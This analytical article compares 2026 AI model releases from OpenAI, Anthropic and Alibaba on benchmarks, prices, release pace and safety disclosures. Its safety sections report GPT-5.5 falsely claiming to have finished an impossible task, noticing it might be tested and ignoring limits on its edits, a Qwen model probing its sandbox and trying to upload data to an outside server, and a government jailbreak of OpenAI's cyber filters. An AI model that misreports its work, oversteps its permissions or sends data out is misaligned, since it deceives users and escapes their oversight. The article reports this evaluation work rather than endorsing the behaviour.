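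By then, Alibaba had changed its policy on its largest models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published the weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a Max model. The downloadable version has 2.4 trillion parameters, handles only text and lacks the hosted version's full 1-million-token context window. Developers who had built on Max-Preview had no weights to fall back on, so they had to retest their prompts and tools on another model.

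## GPT-5.5: higher scores at twice the price

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Paying subscribers could use it that day in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Some of the more expensive plans also included GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra computing power to try several approaches to a question at once.

Developers had to wait a day after launch for API access. OpenAI said this access needed different safeguards and that it was still working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements. An API customer may pass on requests from thousands of people whom OpenAI can't tell apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a field in which customers can label each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. The short delay suggests the safeguards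 were nearly ready at launch.

Larger models usually generate tokens more slowly, but OpenAI says GPT-5.5 takes no longer per token than GPT-5.4. Part of the speed came from OpenAI's own Codex, which analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a chip's cores. These rules made the servers generate tokens more than 20% faster.

### Scores against Opus 4.7

OpenAI published its results alongside those of its rivals. The table shows five of the tests.

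| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete multi-step jobs on the command line | 75.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve long, difficult issues in real software | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate ordinary computer software on its own | 75.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| GDPval | Produce professional work from 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% | 80.3% |
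| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve exceptionally hard mathematics problems | 27.1% | 35.4% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench is about 12 of the 89 tasks, but the two companies used very different reasoning settings. OpenAI set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to xhigh. Anthropic turned Opus 4.7's reasoning off, according to a footnote to its launch post. Opus 4.7 might have scored higher with reasoning on, so the 13-point gap is a poor measure of the difference between the models. GPT-5.5 also came first on Terminal-Bench Hard in independent tests by Artificial Analysis, so it probably is better at this kind of work.

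The 0.7-point gap on OSWorld-Verified is too small to rank the models. The GDPval score is the percentage of tasks on which graders rated the model's work at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, lower than the standard GPT-5.5, which suggests that differences of two or three points mean little. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by about 30 rating points. If these ratings work like chess ratings, GPT-5.5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons.

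FrontierMath is a mathematics test from Epoch AI. In April its hardest part, Tier 4, had 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Models had to submit each answer as a short Python program. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 13 and Opus 4.7 solved 11.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has 28 of those 48 problems, with solutions, so it could in principle have trained its models on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, while a model that had learned the answers would be expected to do better on the ones OpenAI had. But that result doesn't cover GPT-5.5. Epoch AI has since updated the test and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, including two public ones, so later scores aren't directly comparable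 with these.

Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on several other tests in OpenAI's comparison. It led 64.4% to 60.0% on FinanceAgent, which tests financial analysis, and 79.1% to 75.3% on MCP Atlas, which tests software tool use. It also led 46.9% to 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam when neither model used tools.

GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on a test of finding several items in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 32.2% for Opus 4.7. Its 1-million-token window is therefore more useful than theirs for work on a large set of files or documents.

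Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) put GPT-5.5 three points ahead on the firm's index of general ability, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been tied. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of a set of factual questions correctly, more than any other model. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7. Out of 100 such questions, GPT-5.5 would answer 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and decline about six.

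OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But the new model made more claims per answer, so the share of answers with at least one error fell by only 3%.

OpenAI also quoted early users, whom it had chosen. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, had spent days debugging an app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. He then gave the broken version to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to see whether they would come up with a similar rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did.

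### The asterisk on SWE-bench Pro

Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, or about 42 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI put an asterisk on this row, with a note warning that labs have noticed signs of memorisation on the test. The note is still in the Chinese edition of the announcement, *GPT‑5.5 登場* (2026). Memorisation was one of the problems that had led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified.

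The warning probably refers at least partly to Anthropic. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it said its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench, including Pro, as possibly memorised, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. But it didn't publish the number of flagged problems or the score without them, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 would also hold.

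The asterisk is on the name of the test, so it applies to GPT-5.5's score too. ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that OpenAI didn't say whether GPT-5.5 showed signs of memorisation. It may well have, because OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested remembered parts of that older test.

ddxgz concludes that Opus 4.7's lead isn't real. That goes too far, because memorisation would have to account for a net 42 tasks in Opus 4.7's favour to erase it. The lead is uncertain for other reasons too, since the companies used different harnesses and many of the tasks are broken. There is at least some outside support for OpenAI's numbers: CAIS reproduced its reported GPT-5.4 results using Codex as the harness.

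A newer test put the two companies in the opposite order. In May the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of them, 16 points more than the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. That lead is about 18 tasks. SWE-bench Pro is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.7 was the better programmer.

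### How many tokens would cancel the price rise

OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 in the API, twice the price of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro costs $30 for input and $180 for output. OpenAI justified the increase by saying that GPT-5.5 is more capable and needs far fewer tokens for the same work. It also said it had tuned Codex so that most users would get better results with fewer tokens.

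GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, so a job costs the same on both only if GPT-5.5 uses half as many tokens. This assumes that input and output tokens fall by the same proportion. Shorter answers alone may not offset the higher price, especially for agents, which use many more input tokens than output tokens.

Suppose GPT-5.4 reads 400,000 tokens during a programming job and writes 20,000. Without caching, the job costs $1.00 for input and $0.30 for output, or $1.30. If GPT-5.5 reads the same amount and writes 40% fewer tokens, the job costs $2.00 plus $0.36, or $2.36, which is 82% more. Even if GPT-5.5 wrote nothing, its input alone would cost more than the whole job did with GPT-5.4. To break even, GPT-5.5 also has to read less, for example by finishing in fewer steps.

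Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 on its set of tests, close to the reduction OpenAI had described. The total cost rose by about 20%, as one would expect if output tokens made up most of the bill, since doubling the price and using 40% fewer tokens gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Customers on OpenRouter saw larger increases. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) analysed requests from people who switched to GPT-5.5 after mainly using GPT-5.4.

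| Tokens in the prompt | Change in median answer length | Change in average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

Answers became shorter only for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and their median length didn't fall by half in any group. Summerville says the shorter answers offset part of the price rise, but they can't explain much of that offset for the longest prompts. A request with 90,000 tokens cost about 6.7 cents on GPT-5.4 at the average rate he gives for its group. The median answer in that group had 188 tokens and cost less than 0.3 cents, so cutting it by 28% would save only about 1% of the bill. A few very long answers could make the average saving larger. Customers may also have had more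 of their input cached during the second period, which, unlike the first, included a weekend.

Summerville's figures also measure the cost per token, not per finished job. If GPT-5.5 solves a problem in six requests where GPT-5.4 needed ten, the customer saves money that doesn't show up in the table. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that the cost per task is the figure that matters. Artificial Analysis measures the cost of a fixed set of tasks, but its tests may not resemble a customer's work. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens, but neither Summerville nor Artificial Analysis found a saving large enough to cancel the price rise.

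Customers could also save money by choosing a lower effort level. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 4.7 at maximum effort on its index, and running the tests cost about $1,200, compared with $4,800 for Opus 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the same score for about $900.

### A new proof about Ramsey numbers

OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-5.5, working in a custom harness, had helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers. These numbers describe how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains a given kind of pattern.

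At a party, any two guests either know each other or are strangers. The Ramsey number R(k, ℓ) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees either k people who all know one another or ℓ people who are all strangers. These numbers are extremely hard to calculate. Mathematicians know fewer than 30 exactly, and R(3, 10) isn't one of them, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*. In "off-diagonal" Ramsey numbers, k and ℓ differ, often by a lot.

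The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how much the Ramsey number R(k, ℓ) grows when ℓ increases by one. The three-page paper *On the ratio of R(k, ℓ) and R(k, ℓ+ 1)* proves that for any fixed k, the ratio R(k, ℓ+1)/R(k, ℓ) approaches 1 as ℓ grows, so the increase becomes tiny compared with the number itself. According to the paper, the proof came from an internal OpenAI model.

The proof works by contradiction. For k = 4, it goes roughly like this:

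1. Suppose that R(4, ℓ+1) is at least 10% larger than R(4, ℓ) for arbitrarily large values of ℓ. Take the largest possible party that has neither four people who all know one another nor ℓ+1 people who are all strangers. It has N = R(4, ℓ+1) − 1 guests.
2. Pick any guest. The people this guest doesn't know can't include ℓ mutual strangers, because adding the guest would make ℓ+1. There must therefore be fewer than R(4, ℓ) of them, which means that every guest knows at least about 9% of the party.
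3. When everyone knows so many people, a standard technique called dependent random choice finds a special group of guests. The group is a small but fixed share of the party, and any two people in it have at least ℓ+1 acquaintances in common.
4. If two people in the group knew each other, at least two of their ℓ+1 common acquaintances would also know each other, since the party has no ℓ+1 mutual strangers. That would make four people who all know one another, which step 1 rules out. So everyone in the group is a stranger to everyone else in it, and the group has at most ℓ people.
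5. But N grows almost as fast as ℓ² or faster, so a fixed share of N eventually exceeds ℓ. This contradicts step 4, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

The same argument works for any smaller percentage in step 1. For larger k, the proof similarly splits the k people into two halves. All the tools were already known. The new idea was that a large jump between consecutive Ramsey numbers would require a party in which everyone knows many people, and that such a party can't exist.

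OpenAI says the proof was later verified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's Erdős proof in Lean 4*, by Choi, presents a formal version that expands the three pages to about 2,700 lines and covers both the new argument and the three older results that the paper relies on.

The theorem answers Erdős's question, but it doesn't establish how fast the numbers themselves grow. A month later, Bradač (2026) made a larger advance on that problem in *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers*, proving a lower bound with the same main power of ℓ, ℓᵏ⁻¹, as the upper bound from 1935. OpenAI's proof is still an original result in a central area of mathematics. It is less informative about the product customers bought, because OpenAI used an internal version and didn't say in its announcement how many other problems it had given the model.

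### "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could lead to severe harm under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.5 "High" in both cybersecurity and the combined area of biology and chemistry, the same ratings it had given GPT-5.4. In July, it also gave these ratings to the next generation, GPT-5.6, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

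A model would reach the next cybersecurity level, "Critical", if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend several days looking for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. The model found plausible memory errors and in some cases gained partial control over how a program behaved, but it never produced a complete attack. OpenAI says the model's main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

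The model did better on OpenAI's 15 simulated networks, completing 14 compared with 11 for GPT-5.4, though one success in 16 attempts was enough for a network to count as completed. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, it scored 81.8%, nearly nine points more than Opus 4.7 and close to the score of Anthropic's withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Tests by an outside security company, Irregular, also showed an improvement. GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long hacking challenges at least once, while GPT-5.4 solved five. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, and the average cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7 despite the higher token price.

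The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-5.5 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 never did. The best model the institute had tested succeeded in three. The network had no active defences, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured higher scores for GPT-5.5 than for earlier GPT models, but its experts found only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves.

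In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 was among the best models on tests of expert knowledge and exceeded all of SecureBio's human expert scores. The results on practical tasks were less clear, partly because the model often refused. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological abilities over a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

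### Stricter filters and trusted access

OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity filters for GPT-5.5 and warned that some users might find them annoying at first. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the activity and blocks high-risk answers. For ordinary users, the filters now also block large-scale automated searches for security flaws and help combining several flaws into one attack.

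Defenders need some of the same abilities, for example to prove that a flaw in their own software is dangerous. OpenAI lets them apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified users fewer restrictions. Organisations that protect critical infrastructure can apply for more permissive models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, but must meet strict security requirements.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version stopped its attack because of a configuration error in the version OpenAI gave it. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside tests.

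### Honesty in programming work

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind, and Apollo found no evidence that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of earlier models. But 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.5's good results harder to interpret.

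When OpenAI replayed its employees' programming sessions with GPT-5.5, the model misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. It treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or started editing when the user had only asked a question. Serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models. The system card also reports that GPT-5.5 was better than its predecessors at avoiding accidental deletions and preserving users' changes.

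## How fast each company released, and what it tested first

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, Alibaba had released four Qwen3.6 models in 20 days. Anthropic had released one model to the general public in the same period. Alibaba's four models belong to one generation, so the time a company takes to replace one generation with the next is a better measure of its pace than the number of models it releases.

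### Days between generations

| Company | Previous generation | April release | Days between | Following generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5, 16 February | Qwen3.6-Plus, 2 April | 45 | Qwen3.7-Max, 20 May (48 days) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 5 March | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 | GPT-5.6, July (about ten weeks or more) |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, 5 February | Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 | Opus 4.8, late May (about six weeks) |

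Alibaba's interval was the shortest by this count, but only four days shorter than OpenAI's. It starts on the date that GMT8 Press' *Qwen3.5-Plus reaches the peak of the world's strongest open-source model* (2026) gives for the first Qwen3.5 model.

Alibaba's lead disappears when comparing models of the same size. It released the smaller Qwen3.5 models after 16 February and by 2 March, so it took 51 to 64 days to replace Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.6-27B. That was slower than OpenAI but faster than Anthropic.

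Anthropic took 70 days to release Opus 4.7 but only about six weeks to follow it with Opus 4.8. Alibaba's gaps between flagships grew from 48 days in May to 74 in August and 106 in November. These changes are much larger than the four-day difference between Alibaba and OpenAI, so the April intervals don't show that Alibaba was the faster company.

A short interval between releases doesn't guarantee a large improvement. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after OpenAI's previous model and scored less than a point higher on SWE-bench Pro and almost eight points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after Anthropic's previous model and scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and four points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

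Caixin Global (2026) reports that Alibaba had reorganised its AI teams into a unit called Alibaba Token Hub to improve its models faster, in response to competition from ByteDance and DeepSeek.

### Four models for different buyers

Companies could rent Qwen3.6-Plus to read a whole repository, or pay more for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview to get Alibaba's best results. Developers with a good graphics card could download Qwen3.6-27B, or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B if they cared more about speed. The four models probably shared much of their training data and methods, so producing them took far less work than producing four successive generations would have.

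Anthropic and OpenAI cover part of this range with a single model each. Opus 4.7 customers can usually save money by choosing a lower effort level, and Anthropic also sells cheaper Sonnet models. But neither company published the weights of its April model, so developers can't run either one on their own computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also released models other than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that month. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro alongside GPT-5.5. These bring the two companies' combined total to four, the same as Alibaba's, although GPT-5.5 Pro is only a variant of GPT-5.5. By the time it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI was also offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to some organisations.

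### Hosted flagships and downloadable smaller models

Alibaba withheld the weights of its two strongest April models and published those of the two smaller ones. Qwen3.6-Plus was its third hosted release in three days. Ding contrasts this with DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that usually publish weights to encourage people to use their models. In February, Alibaba had published the weights of the largest Qwen3.5 model, which GMT8 Press calls Qwen3.5-Plus. About six weeks later, it offered Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service.

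*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* concludes that Alibaba wanted revenue from its best models more than it wanted as many users as possible, and links the change to the turnover among Qwen's leaders. But Alibaba had been withholding the weights of its top-tier models since late 2025, months before Junyang Lin resigned, so the departures can't have started the policy.

Free models can help Alibaba's cloud business. A developer might try Qwen on a laptop, build a product around it and then need more computing power. Alibaba can rent that developer a server, or sell access to the same model or a larger one that works with similar prompts. But anyone can host a model with open weights, and eight companies host Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The developer has a reason to choose Alibaba only if it sells something the others don't have, such as a hosted flagship. The free models and the hosted flagship therefore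 complement each other, although it is unclear how many users of the free models become customers.

Alibaba changed its mind about flagships twice in the following months:

| Date (2026) | Flagship | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 2 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Open within a week, in a text-only version |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Qwen3.7-Max appeared anonymously on the voting site Arena about six days before Alibaba unveiled it, according to labindex, a site that tracks AI models. It scored 57 points on Artificial Analysis' index, five more than Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and the most of any Chinese model at the time. It generated 97 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 36 million. That output alone would have cost about $730 at the model's price of $7.50 per million output tokens.

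In August, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted model and promised to release the weights the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release of the weights as an answer to Moonshot AI, which a few weeks earlier had released Kimi K3, until then the largest and best open-weight model. That motive is plausible, and releasing the weights also put less revenue at risk than the model's size might suggest. With 2.4 trillion parameters, the model takes up at least 1.2 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so most customers would have to rent it from someone. The downloadable version was also more limited than the full one, which gave customers a reason to rent the full version from Alibaba.

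Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Five days later it made the model generally available and kept the weights closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had published, so the decision looks like a return to its usual practice.

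Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 40% less than Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba says the average task on Work360, its own test of office work, cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and costs $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. As in April, Alibaba's claim to lead some American rivals in programming depends on the test. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one version of DeepSWE, compared with 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

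Alibaba was more reliable about releasing the weights of its smaller models. It published those of Qwen3.8-27B in August, and those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another small model, were available by October.

### What the companies published about safety

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a long system card for their April model. Alibaba appears to have published no equivalent for any of the Qwen3.6 models. Their launch posts mainly cover test scores, features and access.

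The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, collected evidence on nine companies and seven outside experts graded that evidence. For Alibaba, the index examined an earlier model, which it calls Qwen 3.5 Max.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming, manipulation | The same, except manipulation | None mentioned |
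| Outside testing before release | The UK's AI Security Institute | Several organisations, including the UK and US government institutes | No public mention |
| Reward for finding ways around safeguards | Up to $35,000 | $25,000 for the first complete success | No public programme found |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Grade for risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F |

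The entries for Alibaba don't strictly cover Qwen3.6. But the institute collected evidence until 3 June, six weeks after the last of the four April releases, and found no published safety framework from Alibaba. Such a framework sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do about them.

Alibaba may have run tests without publishing them, but unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it didn't answer the institute's survey, which covered unpublished practices. The experts credited Alibaba for its models' better-than-expected results on safety benchmarks, for disclosing more than its peers about its models' misbehaviour, and for having both its Qwen team and its security team work on safety.

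For actual harms, a category that includes those benchmark results, Alibaba got a C−, OpenAI a C and Anthropic a B−. These grades were much closer than the ones for risk assessment, so the evidence that Alibaba published less is stronger than the evidence that its models behaved worse.

Alibaba also publishes safety tools that other researchers use. One is Qwen3Guard, a model that labels answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), a study of how to train models to notice hidden dangers in requests, used Qwen3Guard as the judge in its experiments.

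The law probably explains part of the difference in documentation. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. China has draft standards and official guidance that recommend similar testing. The Future of Life Institute lists one binding local rule on risk assessment, from Shenzhen, and it doesn't apply to Alibaba's models.

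The American companies' testing had gaps too. Neither ran a human uplift trial on its April model. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing those who use it with those who don't. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many of its staff had begun using GPT-5.5. Participants in either company's reward programme must sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public may never learn what they found.

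### Whether testing slowed the American labs

A company that tests for weeks before each release could fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester lasted two to three weeks. Three weeks is 43% of the 49 days between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI gave testers early versions as well as the final candidate, so much of their work could overlap with development, and the delay from testing was probably much shorter than three weeks.

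The release dates give little support to the idea that routine testing slowed releases much. OpenAI took only four days longer than Alibaba to replace its previous generation. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 about six weeks after Opus 4.7, again with a system card. Both companies might have been faster without the tests.

Testing had a clearer effect on the release of Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it because of what it had learned about the model's hacking ability, and the public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, a successor with stricter safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Faster testing would have done little to shorten the delay, which came from the danger the tests revealed and the government's response.

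Competition can also make companies less willing to wait. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend partly on what their competitors do. A competitor that releases strong models without published tests gives those companies another reason not to pause.

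### What outsiders can check

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model lets many independent people examine it, instead of only its maker and a few chosen testers. Outsiders did test the two downloadable Qwen3.6 models. CiberIA (2026), a project that evaluates AI behaviour, published an assessment of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reliability and reasoning about risk 13 days after the model's release. The vulnerability study by García-Carrasco and colleagues is more informative about the two models' hacking ability, a subject the American system cards also cover, but the researchers didn't examine whether the models would refuse a criminal's request.

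Researchers can test a model's refusals without open weights. *SafeHarbor* (2026), which proposes a safety filter for AI agents, compared Qwen3-32B, an older downloadable model, with two hosted models. Qwen3-32B refused 40.8% of harmful requests, GPT-5 69.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80.1%. The filter raised Qwen3-32B's rate to 94.3%, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.1% to 17.6%. These results don't apply directly to Qwen3.6, which is a later generation.

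Open weights matter more for experiments inside the model. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's recognition of tests, which requires access to the weights. Outsiders could try the same experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are open, but not on Opus 4.7. They still can't inspect how Alibaba made the model. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, found that the company didn't adequately explain how it acquired its training data.

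Outsiders have found at least one worrying case. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, read the computer's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

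The model did this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and it wrote a normal rule when Cohere repeated the request. Researchers consulted by the news site TechCrunch thought a quirk of training was a more likely cause than espionage. Cohere said it couldn't tell. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that running a model on one's own servers isn't enough to keep data safe. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its advice to restrict what a model can access is sensible whatever the cause.

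The case supports both sides of the argument. Cohere, an outsider, found the problem because it could run the model in a closed environment and record everything the model did. A test of 10,000 calls before release would probably have missed such rare behaviour, since it had less than a 10% chance of appearing even once. But by the time Cohere found the problem, people had already downloaded the model, and Alibaba can't recall or repair their copies. A company that hosts its model can correct such a fault on its own servers.

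Anyone can also change an open model after its maker has tested it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties don't automatically carry over to versions other people develop from it. One such version, *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, would need its own safety tests. A company that plans to publish weights should also test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

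The argument about outside scrutiny doesn't apply to Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the strongest of the four models, because outsiders had neither a system card nor weights for them. They could only send requests to Alibaba's service and study the answers. Both models had lower programming scores than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which makes it plausible that they were weaker and so needed less testing, but those scores don't measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

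Alibaba said more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data on defensive security work, such as finding and fixing flaws, but removed data meant to make a model better at attacks. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan notes that the changes followed outside scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including by Cohere. But Cohere published its findings only 16 days before the Qwen4-Max preview, so Alibaba had probably chosen most of the training data before then.

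## How the six models compared in ability and price

Anthropic and OpenAI charged several times as much for their April models as Alibaba did for any of its four. Their advantage in ability is harder to judge, because each company tested its own models.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Who ran the tests | List price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 69.4% | Anthropic | $5.00 / $25.00 |
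| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 82.7% | OpenAI | $5.00 / $30.00 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 57.3% | 65.4% | Alibaba | $1.30 / $7.80 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.6% | 61.6% | Alibaba | $0.50 / $3.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.5% | 59.3% | Alibaba | $0.60 / $3.60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49.5% | 51.5% | Alibaba | $0.38 / $2.25 |

Alibaba published the scores for Qwen3.6-Plus as a chart, and the table uses the numbers in ToolHalla's *Qwen 3.6 Plus Review* (2026). The Terminal-Bench score is consistent with what Alibaba Cloud said, that Max-Preview gained 3.8 points over Plus. The table lists what Alibaba charges to run the two downloadable models on its own servers, according to Artificial Analysis and Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

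The 27B model costs more per token than Plus, although it scores lower on both tests. Plus, a mixture-of-experts model, may cost less because it uses fewer parameters for each token.

The American lead differs greatly between the two tests. Max-Preview, at about a quarter of GPT-5.5's price, is only 1.3 points behind it on SWE-bench Pro but 17 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

### Why the scores aren't strictly comparable

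Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran the test in its own harness, which probably raised the scores it reported relative to Anthropic's. The chart that ToolHalla copied gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 57.1%, while Anthropic reported 53.4% for the newer Opus 4.6, which is unlikely to be worse at fixing bugs.

The gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and Opus 4.7 may be larger than the 7.7 points in the table. Plus scored 0.5 points below Opus 4.5 in Alibaba's test, and Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points above Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's. If Opus 4.6 was at least as good as Opus 4.5, Plus was behind Opus 4.7 by 11 points or more. This estimate is rough because a point may not mean the same thing on the two versions of the test.

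On Terminal-Bench, the companies used different reasoning settings and may have set different time limits. Opus 4.7's score may understate its ability because Anthropic ran it with reasoning off.

CAIS partly addresses this problem by running every model on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. This makes the conditions equal, but it can disadvantage models trained to use other tools.

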